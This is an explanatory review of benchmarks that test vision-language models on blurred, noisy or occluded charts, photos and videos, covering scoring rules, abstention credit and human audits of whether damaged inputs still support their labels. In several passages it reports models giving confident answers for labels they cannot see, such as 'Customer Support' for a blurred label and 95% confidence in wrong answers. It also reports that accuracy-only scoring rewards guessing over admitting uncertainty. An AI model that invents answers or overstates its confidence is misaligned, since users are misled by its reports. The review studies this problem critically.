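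In a separate test, Shin and colleagues covered as much as 7% of each chart with patches. Software placed the patches over printed text, such as axis labels and legends, and over regions that a vision network gave the most weight. This lowered the three models' scores by 10 to 12 points. Patches of similar total area in the corners, in scattered squares or in one random block lowered scores by 1 to 8 points, so the difference comes from what the patches covered. The models often did not mention that anything was covered.

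### What the flagged replies do to the score

The original false statement remains the only correct answer, however badly the chart is damaged. A reply counts as wrong if it names several statements without settling on one, finds nothing false, or picks only a true statement. Shin and colleagues don't explain how they scored replies that asked for a clearer picture, but these presumably got zero because they don't single out the false statement.

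If every flagged reply was marked wrong, Claude got 45 of the other 75 questions right under strong motion blur, or 60%, and GPT-4o got 54 of 80 right under strong defocus blur, or 67.5%. Excluding the flagged replies reduces Claude's drop from its clean score from 31 points to 16, and GPT-4o's from 16 points to 2.5. On that assumption, most of GPT-4o's apparent loss of accuracy comes from refusals.

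The recalculated figures depend heavily on this assumption, because a model can flag the blur and still pick the right statement, and some of the correct answers may have come from flagged replies. If every flagged reply was correct, accuracy on the rest would be only 20 of 75 (27%) for Claude and 34 of 80 (42.5%) for GPT-4o. Even if the assumption holds, the models probably flagged the worst charts, which leaves an easier set behind. The recalculated figures describe how reliable the models were when they answered without flagging a problem, and they can't replace the scores for all 100 charts.

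### Why guessing beats declining

Refusing to answer scores worse on average than guessing at random, which picks the right one of five statements 20% of the time. If Claude's 25 flagged replies all scored zero, guessing on those charts instead would have raised its expected score from 45 to 50. Ruling out two wrong statements on each chart and guessing among the other three would have raised it to about 53. Guessing would also have produced 17 to 20 more wrong answers that users might believe.

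Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this holds for any test that gives refusals and errors the same zero. Their remedy is to give a refusal partial credit, t, so that guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above t. Deducting L marks for each error has the same effect if

t = L / (1 + L)

On a five-way choice, declining to answer scores better than a blind guess if it earns a credit above 0.2. That threshold is equivalent to deducting a quarter of a mark per error. With a credit of 0.5, Claude's 25 refusals would have raised its score to 57.5, whereas random guesses would have raised it to 50 on average.

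The scoring rule can change which system looks better. Kalai and colleagues had models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but under a rule that deducted one mark for each error, it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28. They also recommend stating the rule in the prompt so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess. These were text questions, but the same arithmetic applies to questions about charts.

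*VB* also gives fixed partial credit for abstaining. A correct answer scores the model's stated confidence, and a wrong answer scores zero at any confidence. An unsure model can therefore gain by abstaining, but a model that answers should always report a confidence of 1, because overstating it is not penalized.

A model can earn partial credit even by declining to read legible charts. Telling justified refusals from unjustified ones requires knowing which charts people can read. In VizWiz, crowd workers' refusals provide this information for its images. CHART NOISe also gives no credit for narrowing five statements down to two, whereas KIE-HVQA can give credit for a partly correct number.

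CHART NOISe has no "cannot tell" option, and if one were added, its wording could matter. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small VLMs on images in fog and murky water. In thick fog, one model declined 85% of the questions when the option gave an unclear image as the reason, but only 53% when it read "I don't know". Another model chose the unclear-image option for 96% of the questions about clean images. A benchmark should therefore try several wordings and test each on clean charts as well as damaged ones.

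### Could people read these charts?

Shin and colleagues write that models often answered "even when the charts were indistinguishable to humans", but they report no test of whether people could answer the questions. The claim may be true of some charts, including the example they print, but the scores make it implausible for most of the set.

Gemini correctly answered questions about 77 of the 100 charts with strong motion blur and flagged none. If it knew some answers and guessed blindly on the rest, it knew about 71. Most of these charts must therefore still have contained useful evidence. Claude flagged 25 of them, and if Gemini's errors were spread evenly, Gemini answered about 19 of those 25 correctly. Many of Claude's refusals may have been honest reports of what it could see, but they don't show that the charts were unreadable.

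For *CHAOS*, another benchmark of damaged charts, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) did ask people whether they could read the charts. They showed 42 participants one chart for each of ten kinds of damage, starting with the strongest of ten levels so that nobody had already seen a clearer version. Participants who said they could read the chart got a question about it, and the others saw it at the next weaker level of damage.

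CHART NOISe uses these results to set three difficulty levels for each kind of damage. "Easy" is the strongest damage at which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly, either at that level or at a stronger one. "Middle" is the level at which the most people first answered correctly, and "hard" is the strongest level at which anyone did. One correct answer among 42 people could be luck, so nearly everyone may well be unable to read a label at the hard level.

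| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 24.9 |

ChartAssistant, a model trained for charts, lost 32 points at the easy level. The model looks fragile, since nearly all the participants could cope with this much damage and Qwen lost only 2 points. Scores at the hard level are much more difficult to interpret. Moured and colleagues also set each level using a single chart and then applied it to 2,500 questions, but a level that spares a bar chart with large labels could make a crowded line chart unreadable.

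How much fading matters depends on the question. Participants had to find the number of arrivals in Botswana in 1996 on a chart whose green and purple lines had faded to similar colours. Three quarters of them got it wrong, although they had first said that they could read the chart. Asking people whether an image looks readable is therefore a poor way to test whether they can answer a question about it. In the benchmark, only about 2% of the questions depend on accurate colour, and fading harmed the models less than any other type of damage.

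Moured and colleagues also gave four models all-black images, and the models still scored between 8% and 18%. Some of the questions are about general knowledge, such as the leading cause of death in the United States. Others contain most of the answer, like a number sequence with one gap, and the scoring accepts numerical answers within 5% of the true value. Scores on damaged charts should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero.

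Shin and colleagues suggest screening charts with ARNIQA, an image-quality model. Its average rating fell with severity for all ten corruptions, but it poorly predicts which charts models can answer questions about. Strong pixelation got the lowest rating by far, −0.026, yet the three models averaged 69 correct answers on those charts, compared with 57 under strong motion blur, which was rated 0.196. A cut-off between the two ratings would reject the pixelated charts and keep the blurred ones, which the models read less well.

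### Blurring one label at a time

A more direct approach is to destroy a known piece of evidence and then ask about that piece. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) does this in SciFigBench, a set of 250 bar, line and pie charts from 187 scientific papers. The software locates the important detail before destroying it, so this isn't corruption in the usual sense.

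The benchmark has 228 blurred elements that can't be recovered from the rest of the figure and 215 that can. For example, a blurred dataset name under a group of bars may appear nowhere else, so a model should respond that the name is unreadable. If a number above a bar is blurred but the bar's height and the axis still show its value, the model should work out the number from them.

Text-recognition software first locates all the text in a figure. GPT-4o then proposes elements to blur and writes questions about them. A program fades the chosen text towards grey and blurs it heavily. Human annotators confirm each target or replace it, which took them about 100 hours, or 14 minutes per confirmed element.

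The evaluated model gets the question without any hint that the figure has been altered. GPT-4o judges whether the reply expresses uncertainty, whether it gives a specific answer and whether that answer is correct. A reply can both express uncertainty and give an answer.

| Model | Admits it can't read a lost element, when asked about it | Admits it in a general description | Correct share of specific answers about inferable elements |
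|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 2% | 15% |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the lost elements. When the label "Academic Funding" was blurred in one chart, it answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the figure. It described clean figures slightly better than Gemini did, so weaker perception is unlikely to explain why it admitted uncertainty less often than Gemini. GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty more often when describing a figure freely than when asked directly, and Oamen and colleagues suspect that a direct question pressures a model to answer.

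Across the eight models tested, 5% to 14% of the specific answers about supposedly unrecoverable elements were correct. Some must be lucky guesses, since a missing method name in a machine-learning paper has a limited number of likely candidates. Others may have been correct because the rest of the figure revealed more than the annotators realised. The annotators approved the targets, but Oamen and colleagues report no test in which people answered the questions from the blurred figures.

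The figures for inferable elements exclude replies that gave no specific answer, so a model that declined the difficult half and got the easy half right would score 100%. Gemini's lead in this column may therefore be partly due to its caution. Reporting how often each model declined on inferable elements would show whether it can tell them apart from elements that can't be inferred, or becomes cautious whenever it notices damage.

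The results also need care because GPT-4o both wrote the questions and judged the answers. When Oamen and colleagues compared its judgements of general descriptions with those of human annotators, it caught only 2 of the 30 descriptions in which people had found invented content. Judging a reply about a blurred label is easier, because GPT-4o is given the blurred text and the expected answer. But they report no human check of those judgements, and they tested a second model as judge or question writer only on other parts of the benchmark. The 63-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2 is probably too large to come from judging errors, but such errors could easily change the order of the models between 5% and 19%.

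## VLM-RobustBench and counting questions: one corruption, many kinds of question

CHART NOISe uses one question format and one kind of picture. Broader tests of vision-language models mix questions about colours, positions, printed words and numbers, and average the results. The same blur can make counting impossible without making a question about colour any harder, so the average depends heavily on which questions the benchmark includes.

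### Five measures in one score

In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) applied 14 corruptions at five severities to 3,000 everyday photographs with about 16,000 questions. They kept the original answers and tested six models. Shot noise and zoom blur lowered accuracy the most, by 24% and 22% relative to the clean photographs, while brightness changes lowered it by 7%.

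The benchmark combines its results in a single Visual Robustness Error (VRE). If E₀ is a model's error rate on clean images and E₁ to E₅ are its error rates at the five severities, the ingredients are:

- the first drop, (E₁ − E₀) / E₀
- the range, (highest E − lowest E) / lowest E
- the slope of a straight line fitted to the error rates
- the average error rate
- the average rise above E₀

The software rescales each of the five components to a 0 to 1 range across all the models and corruptions tested, then averages them. Users can change the weights.

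ViLT, an older and smaller model, has the best VRE, but LLaVA-13B answered more questions correctly on both clean photographs (79.8% against 71.3%) and corrupted ones (72.5% against 65.7%). Ishmam and colleagues rightly conclude that an accurate model isn't necessarily a robust one, but their formulas exaggerate the contrast. If both models got an extra 5% of the questions wrong at severity 1, ViLT's first drop would be 0.05/0.287, or 0.17, and LLaVA-13B's would be 0.05/0.202, or 0.25. LLaVA-13B would score worse because it made fewer mistakes on clean photographs. The rescaling also makes each model's VRE depend on which other models were tested.

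### 133 versions of every picture

*VLM-RobustBench*, by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), covers far more kinds of damage. It has 42 corruptions, each at low, mid and high strength, plus seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours. That makes 133 altered versions of each picture. It uses 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question and covers academic subjects from art to pharmacy. The main results are averages over nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

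The table shows how many percentage points the models lost. The figures for the three high-strength corruptions are averages of the published results for individual models and model families.

| Change to the picture | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur, high | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
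| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| No picture at all | 46.7 | 11.9 |

Most other image changes had little effect. Even the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' MMBench scores by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are good at interpreting what a picture means but fragile when its geometry changes.

VLM-RobustBench describes no test of whether people could still answer the questions. It does address the objection that the corruptions simply destroy the pictures, noting that low-strength glass blur, which looks mild, hurts performance more than many changes that look severe. That is a fair argument that models are fragile to glass blur, but it doesn't show that fragility explains the largest drop in the table.

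Upsampling enlarges a picture, which by itself removes nothing. The paper attributes the loss to artefacts of interpolation, the step that fills in the new pixels, but its published settings give only the enlargement factor, which is 6 at high strength, and not whether the picture is then cropped to its original size. If it is cropped, a thirty-sixth of the scene is left, and most of the 31-point loss could come from missing information. If the model receives the whole enlarged picture, a person would have no trouble with it, and nearly all the loss is a failure of the model. Showing a few dozen of these pictures to ten people would reveal which explanation is right.

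The Qwen models lost fewer points on MMBench as glass blur got stronger, with drops of 7.0 points at low strength, 5.6 at mid and 4.1 at high. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the picture. Only the amount of smoothing is listed as changing with strength, so the higher levels may hide some of the jagged edges that the swapping creates. Across all models and corruptions, losses did not rise steadily with strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, though many of the MMMU-Pro reversals are probably noise.

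The benchmark reports several scores rather than a single VRE, including a model's worst drop and the share of the 133 settings in which it loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Another score follows ImageNet-C and divides each model's errors by those of a reference model. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9% relative to Gemma-3-12B. But its error rate on clean images is already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so the score is almost uninformative about corruption. This happens because most of the 133 settings barely affect accuracy, and averaging over them reproduces the ranking on clean images.

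### Flipped pictures with the old answers

Some corruptions in VLM-RobustBench make the stored answer wrong. A horizontal flip moves a person from the left to the right, and colour inversion turns a red bus cyan and a white cat black. The benchmark still scores every reply against the original answer letter, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly gets no credit on these questions.

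Saxena and colleagues call the drops from colour inversion and vertical flips catastrophic, and strange for such trivial operations. At least some of the loss from colour inversion must come from correct answers being marked wrong, but nobody has counted how many. A vertical flip is a better test because it doesn't swap left and right, although it does reverse "above" and "below". The paper also recommends adding flips to training, but doing so without changing the answers would teach a model to ignore the difference between left and right.

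For a question such as "How many dogs are there?", all of these changes are harmless.

### Questions that don't need the picture

The last row of the table above is a baseline for the others. Without any picture, the models still scored about 41% on MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would give 10%. Their clean average on MMMU-Pro is only 36%, so they can reach two thirds of that score from the text alone.

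If a model can answer a question from its wording alone, as with some questions in *CHAOS*, it can still do so however corrupted the image is. Adding such questions to a benchmark makes every model look more robust. Strong zoom blur lowers scores by similar amounts on MMBench (11.7 points) and MMMU-Pro (9.0 points), but that is a quarter of what the picture contributes on MMBench and three quarters on MMMU-Pro.

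Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each drop by the gain from having the picture. This is an improvement, but the ratio is unstable when the gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gains 7.1 points from the pictures in MMMU-Pro and loses 7.4 under strong upsampling, a ratio of more than 100%. The paper calls such corruptions "truly adversarial", but the loss exceeds the gain by only 0.3 points, which is one or two questions out of 532.

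A model that makes little use of pictures loses little when they are corrupted. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 35.2 on clean pictures when it answers directly, and its worst drop is 9.0 points. The version trained to reason at length before answering scores 50.0, and its worst drop is 23.1 points. Under their worst corruptions the two score almost the same, 26.2 and 26.9, although the larger drop makes the second model look far more fragile.

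### Four questions about the same letters

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's accuracy depends on what it is asked about an image. Zhou, Yu and colleagues made 250 images of printed text and wrote four multiple-choice questions about each, covering the text's font, size, style (bold or italic, for example) and colour. On clean images, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 81% of the fonts, 52% of the sizes, 34% of the styles and every colour, where guessing would give 25%.

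Blur lowered its overall score by 17.3 points. Colour recognition stayed above 90% even under severe damage, because a red word stays red when blurred. Colour makes up a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the other three properties must have fallen by 20 to 23 points on average, leaving it not far above guessing.

The 17.3-point drop depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model. Suppose blur didn't affect accuracy on colour questions but lowered it by 23 points on questions about each of the other properties. If nine in ten questions in a benchmark were about colour, the same model under the same blur would lose only 2.3 points overall.

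The mixture of questions also affects which model looks robust. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the most capable model is also the most fragile, and contrast Gemini with Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored between 46% and 53% however the images were altered. But a model that identified colours correctly and guessed everything else would score about 44%, with or without blur. Qwen started at 51%, only about 7 points above that, so its score had little room to fall.

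Their resolution test has a different problem. On font size, Gemini and GPT-5.2 did no better than chance when the images were shrunk to a quarter of their size, and neither did GPT-5.2 when they were doubled. The paper attributes this to the models being tuned to one resolution. But shrinking an image also makes 48-point text look like 12-point text. If the stored answer stayed at 48, the models were marked against a size the image no longer shows.

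Even separate averages for each type of question can hide which individual questions fail. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of typing error, at four strengths each, giving 400 combinations per question. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly on the clean input, under every image change alone and under every typing error alone. Two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, but 26% to 29% of the questions had at least one failure. Two people checked 300 of the misspelt questions and found that all kept their meaning. The paper describes no such check for the damaged images.

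### Twelve people, two of them lost in the blur

Corruption can easily make objects impossible to count, as with the bicycles in the blurred street photograph. Suppose a picture shows 12 people, and each has an independent 80% chance of staying visible after corruption.

| Question | Chance that the evidence survives |
|---|---|
| Are there any people? | over 99.9% |
| Are there more than five people? | 99.6% |
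| How many people are there? | 7% |

Now suppose blur merges the two smallest people into the background. The stored answer is still 12, but a careful viewer can point to only 10 people and knows that a blur this strong could hide a few more, so the evidence supports "at least 10".

How much credit that viewer gets depends on the scoring rule. Exact match accepts only 12. A tolerance accepts any number close enough to 12, here within 2. A third rule lets the model give a range and checks whether 12 is inside it. That rule alone is easy to cheat with a huge range, so statisticians use a penalty that also counts the width:

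penalty = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the true count

The factor of 40 is 2/0.05. With this factor, a model gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its actual 95% range, with a 2.5% chance that the true value falls below the range and a 2.5% chance that it falls above.

| Answer | Exact match | Within 2 | Range contains 12 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | right | right | right | 0 |
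| 10 | wrong | right | wrong | 80 |
| 10 to 14 | wrong | wrong | right | 4 |
| 0 to 1,000 | wrong | wrong | right | 1,000 |
| At least 10 | wrong | wrong | right | unlimited |

Under exact match, the honest count of 10 is marked wrong, just like an answer of 300, and a model can score only by guessing how many people the blur hid. With the tolerance, 10 passes, but only because the blur hid two people. If it had hidden four, an honest count of 8 would fail. A tolerance also gives credit for small miscounts on clear pictures. Percentages don't help much, because the 5% margin common for charts allows no error on 12 people but an error of up to 12 on a flock of 250 birds.

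Asking for a range keeps the original label usable. The true count is still 12, and a good range should contain it whether or not all 12 people are visible, so nobody has to decide which figures the blur erased. The prompt should ask for an upper limit, though, because "at least 10" is true but has no width to score.

This doesn't work for every picture. If the two people vanish and the wall behind them looks clear and empty, a reasonable viewer may confidently answer "10". The picture then supports a different answer, and a range of 10 to 10 receives the full penalty of 80.

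### Asking models how sure they are

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested ranges on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long since replaced. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities, and left out zoom and motion blur because these may change what a picture means.

Each model answered 65 ordinary questions, 36 easy and 29 hard, and gave its confidence in each answer. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, most clearly on the hard questions, but confidence fell much less. In one example, GPT-4V identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After moderate noise was added to the image, it answered, again with 95% confidence, that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

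For 13 counting questions, each model gave a range that it was supposed to be 95% sure contained the true count. In most conditions, fewer than a quarter of the ranges did. This was already true for the undamaged pictures, so corruption could lower the rate only a little. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. Out of 208 attempts each, GPT-4V declined to answer 9 times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

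The questions were hard by design, and one, about the number of bamboo trees, had no correct answer even on the clean picture because the trunks were out of sight. Borszukovszki and colleagues remark in an appendix that some of the other pictures also "become impossible to answer" at higher severities. The study scores these cases like the rest. That is defensible for answers given as ranges, since a model should give a wider range when it can't see the birds. But the study reports only how often the ranges were right, not how wide they were, so it can't show whether the models widened them as the pictures got worse.

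Software can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, but this may be no better. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on VQAv2 questions but got 56% of them right.

### When the scoring program is wrong

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer. When asked which airline owns a jet, one model answered "Air France", but the scoring program marked it wrong because the stored answer was "Airfrance".

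In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a language model re-examine more than 37,000 such official errors by six models on six benchmarks. Its verdicts agreed well with human reviewers' on a sample of 570. For the four open-weight models, 28% to 48% of the errors on ST-VQA, a test of reading text in photographs, were acceptable answers, compared with at most 4% on a set of machine-written chart questions. Much of the difference comes from the type of answer.

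| Type of answer | Share of official errors that were acceptable |
|---|---|
| Numbers, dates, yes or no | 21% |
| Codes | 21% |
| Words read from the image | 36% |
| Lists | 39% |

Counts are therefore among the safer answers, though a program that wants "7" may still reject "there are seven".

Looser matching can instead accept wrong answers. Erol counts a reply as correct if it contains the stored answer or the stored answer contains it. Taken literally, that rule accepts "2" as the number of people when the stored answer is "12".

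Scoring errors distort a comparison between clean and corrupted images more when they are more common on one set than the other. This may happen because corruption may change how a model phrases its answers. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90 out of 100 questions on clean images and 80 on blurred ones. If the scoring program rejects a tenth of the acceptable answers on clean images and a fifth on blurred ones, where the model hedges more, the scores are 81 and 64. The published drop is 17 points, although the model gave only 10 fewer acceptable answers.

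Ye and colleagues leave corrupted images to future work, so nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. Somewhat reassuringly, Wan and Wang upheld as genuine 57 of the 71 failures they re-examined from their combined tests, after settling disputes over synonyms, stored answers and format. Only four were replies that their automatic judge should clearly have accepted.

Better answer matching can't fix a label that the corrupted image no longer supports. Ye and colleagues gave their judge the question, the stored answer and the reply, but not the image. It would accept "a dozen" for the 12 people in the blurred picture and reject "at least 10", even if the blur made an exact count impossible.

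## SCEval: asking people to answer from the damaged input

The most direct way to test whether a damaged input still supports its label is to have people answer the question from that input. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCEval, which does this for a sample of its items. The annotators see the gold answer only after they have replied.

The benchmark has 273 multiple-choice questions, each about a picture or video with sound. Kang and colleagues took 100 candidates from each of three existing datasets, and a professional annotation team helped them reject 27, for reasons such as broken files or questions that gave away their own answers. They then damaged the picture, the sound or the question's wording in 14 ways, at strengths numbered 10, 30, 50 and 70, and tested 14 models.

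### Can people make it out?

In the first check, annotators judged whether a damaged picture or soundtrack was still interpretable. At least two people looked at each of 19,944 damaged versions, and 16,049 (80.5%) passed. The annotators agreed on 88.7% of the versions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kang and colleagues leave the rejected versions out of every score.

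The table shows how often annotators rejected five kinds of visual damage, and how many points the 14 models lost on average at the highest strength.

| Damage | Rejected at strength 10 | Rejected at strength 70 | Models' average loss at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 7.8% | 82.7% | 3.0 |
| Reduced brightness | 3.2% | 51.6% | 1.3 |
| Motion blur | 2.2% | 11.2% | 2.4 |
| Noise | 2.2% | 2.4% | 11.4 |
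| Low resolution | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.8 |

Noise lowered the models' scores more than any other damage, even though annotators could make out nearly all of the noisy pictures, which suggests that the models are fragile. The models averaged 73.8% on clean input and 61.2% without a picture. Strong noise lowered their scores by about nine tenths as much as removing the picture did.

A model that fails on a recognisable picture isn't necessarily fragile, because the picture may lack the detail that the question depends on. The strongest noise has a spread of 90 brightness levels, presumably out of 255, which averages out over large shapes but much less over small ones. A viewer may easily see a woman holding a cup but be unable to read the word on it.

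### Answering before seeing the label

The second check deals with this problem. An annotator answers the question from the damaged input and can't change the reply afterwards. Only then does the annotator see the gold answer and judge whether it is still defensible. Nobody sees more than one version of an item. Each audited version then falls into one of three groups:

- Gold-preserved: people can answer the question, and the gold answer is still defensible.
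- Stress-only: people can interpret the input, but the gold answer is no longer defensible.
- Uninterpretable: people can't make out the input.

Kang and colleagues audited the clean items, the most harmful damage to each of the three channels, and the most harmful combinations. The last two columns show how many percentage points models and people lost on gold-preserved versions compared with the same clean items.

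| Damaged channels | Versions audited | People's accuracy | Gold answer defensible | Models' loss | People's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 273 | 96.7% | 99.3% | | |
| Question text | 264 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| Picture | 228 | 87.3% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Sound | 210 | 89.6% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Text and picture | 198 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| All three | 184 | 76.2% | 84.8% | 15.5 | 4.6 |

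For the picture, the models lost 8.8 points more than people did, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.2 to 10.2. The agreement figures come from smaller samples with three annotators each. All three agreed on answerability for 86.9% of 168 items, and on whether the gold answer was valid for 91.7% of 121. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for larger groups, was 0.76 and 0.84 respectively.

Noise at strength 70 appears to be the most harmful visual damage. Across all the audited versions, accuracy was lower than on clean items by 9.4 points for people and 11.4 for the models. On gold-preserved versions alone, the loss was 2.2 points for people and 11.0 for the models. People therefore failed mostly when the damage had removed the evidence, while the models also failed when the evidence was still there.

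Some of this contrast may come from how the versions were selected. If the same people's answers decide which versions are answerable, their score on those versions is bound to be high. It would be safer for one group of annotators to select the versions and another to provide the human score.

"Defensible" is also a weaker standard than "can be established". With all three channels damaged, people chose the gold answer 76.2% of the time but accepted it 84.8% of the time, so in at least 8.6% of cases they missed the answer but found it reasonable once they saw it. On clean items, the gap between choosing and accepting is only 2.6 points. Suggesting an answer probably swayed people, as it did with the kitchen objects in COCO, so their blind answers are better evidence than their later judgements.

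The audit can't show that the picture still contains the answer, because people could have answered from the sound even if noise had destroyed the crucial visual detail. The models had the same soundtrack, so their larger loss is still a failure to use evidence. Testing people with no picture would help to settle whether the answer is still visible, but Kang and colleagues report no such test. They gave the models at most eight still frames per video and don't specify whether annotators saw those frames or the moving video, in which noise is easier to see through.

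### What happens when the hard items are discarded

Discarding unreadable pictures can make scores misleading because it changes which questions are left. Suppose that on clean images, a model answers 80% of all questions correctly and 90% of the easier ones that are still answerable under heavy occlusion. If occlusion lowers its accuracy on those easier questions by 8 points, it scores 82% and appears to have improved.

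The occlusion figure in the first table has this weakness. Covering 70% of the picture seems to cost the models only 3 points, but that score is based on about a sixth of the occluded versions. Kang and colleagues state that clean and damaged scores should cover the same items, yet their main table subtracts every damaged score from one clean score for all 273. They do warn that the results for occlusion, brightness and two kinds of missing sound probably understate the harm. (The next section gives a formula that corrects for this selection.)

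The SCEval paper also suggests that discarded items are the most plausible reason some models seem to do better on damaged input. Its figures mostly contradict this for single kinds of damage. At strength 70, 19 of the 196 combinations of model and damage show apparent gains, and 15 of those involve damage that annotators rejected less than 10% of the time. Occlusion, which had by far the most rejections, produced no gains.

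Low resolution is the clearest counterexample. Five of the six Gemini models scored slightly higher on pictures shrunk to 30% of their size, by up to 1.4 points, although annotators rejected only 1.4% of those versions. The rejected versions probably didn't affect the scores at all, because 1.4% of the 277 candidates checked is four, and four candidates were later removed from the benchmark entirely. Chance is a simpler explanation for the gains, since 1.4 points is only about four questions.

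Selection is a much more convincing explanation for some of the results with combined damage. In one test, 70% of the words in each question were missing and software also muted part of the soundtrack. All four models tested scored 3 to 8 points higher with half of the sound muted than with 30% muted. Gemini 3 Flash reached 82.3%, above its score of about 81% on undamaged input. The extra silence is unlikely to have helped. The questions that remained with half the sound muted were probably easier, because when muting was the only damage, annotators had rejected 35% of the half-muted versions and 19% of those with 30% muted.

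### INFACT's audit of 200 questions per operator

In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) used a simpler audit for a benchmark of 9,800 questions about videos. For each kind of damage, they drew 200 damaged videos with their questions and showed them to three annotators who hadn't seen the gold answers. The annotators first judged whether the question was answerable and, if so, chose an option, with disagreements settled by majority vote.

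| Damage | Answerable | Majority chose the gold answer, if answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 100% | 99.5% |
| Video compression | 99.5% | 100% |
| Corrupted subtitles | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Noise designed to fool models | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Misleading captions | 94.0% | 94.5% |

Multiplying the two percentages gives how often the label survives. For misleading captions, this is 89%, noticeably lower than either percentage.

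The models did much worse than the annotators. With motion blur, the 14 models got wrong between 11% and 39% of the questions about what the video shows that they had previously answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which any change to the video could alter. But the blur made almost no questions unanswerable for people, so information loss can explain very little of the models' decline.

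This conclusion holds for INFACT's own blur and noise, but it is hard to apply elsewhere because Yang and colleagues don't publish how strong the blur and noise are. They give a precise setting only for compression, which cuts the bitrate to about 15% of the original. They also don't report how well the annotators agreed with each other. Only one of the 24 question categories is reading text in the scene, so each sample of 200 would contain about eight such questions if the categories were equally represented. Even if people answered all eight correctly, the true failure rate for reading could be as high as 32%.

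### When models decide what is readable

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models, which return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of writing text. For ordinary image damage, it applies noise, defocus blur, brightness changes, JPEG compression and reduced resolution at five severities. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, then answer each question from the damaged picture without seeing the gold answer. A failure by the tested model counts as confirmed only if both judges give the gold answer.

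The table shows the effect on Imajev-4B, one of the tested models. Each figure is the share of questions it answered correctly on the clean picture but got wrong at one or more severities.

| Damage | All failures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 40.0% | 14.8% |
| Reduced resolution | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| Brightness changes | 10.0% | 6.8% |

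The check removes about two thirds of the failures under blur and reduced resolution, but only a third under brightness changes. Blur and shrinking could have destroyed the detail that many questions needed, or the judges could be bad at reading blurred pictures. We can't tell which from the figures, because nobody reports looking at the rejected pictures.

People inspect the pictures in the final set and confirm that the relevant text and details are readable. In one example, the question is how many parcels weigh at most 0.7 kg, and the two parcels are labelled 0.5 kg and 4.9 kg. Mild blur made two of seven models answer 0 instead of 1. The other five answered correctly, which suggests that the labels were legible.

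This design is sensible for collecting genuine failures, since a failure that passes both checks is probably real, but it is a poor way to measure how often models fail on readable pictures. Suppose people can read all of 100 damaged pictures and the tested model fails on 20. If the two judges make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of the pictures, so about 16 of the 20 failures remain. If the judges tend to fail on the same pictures as the tested model, they might both be right on only 8 of the 20. The measured failure rate is then 8% instead of 20%.

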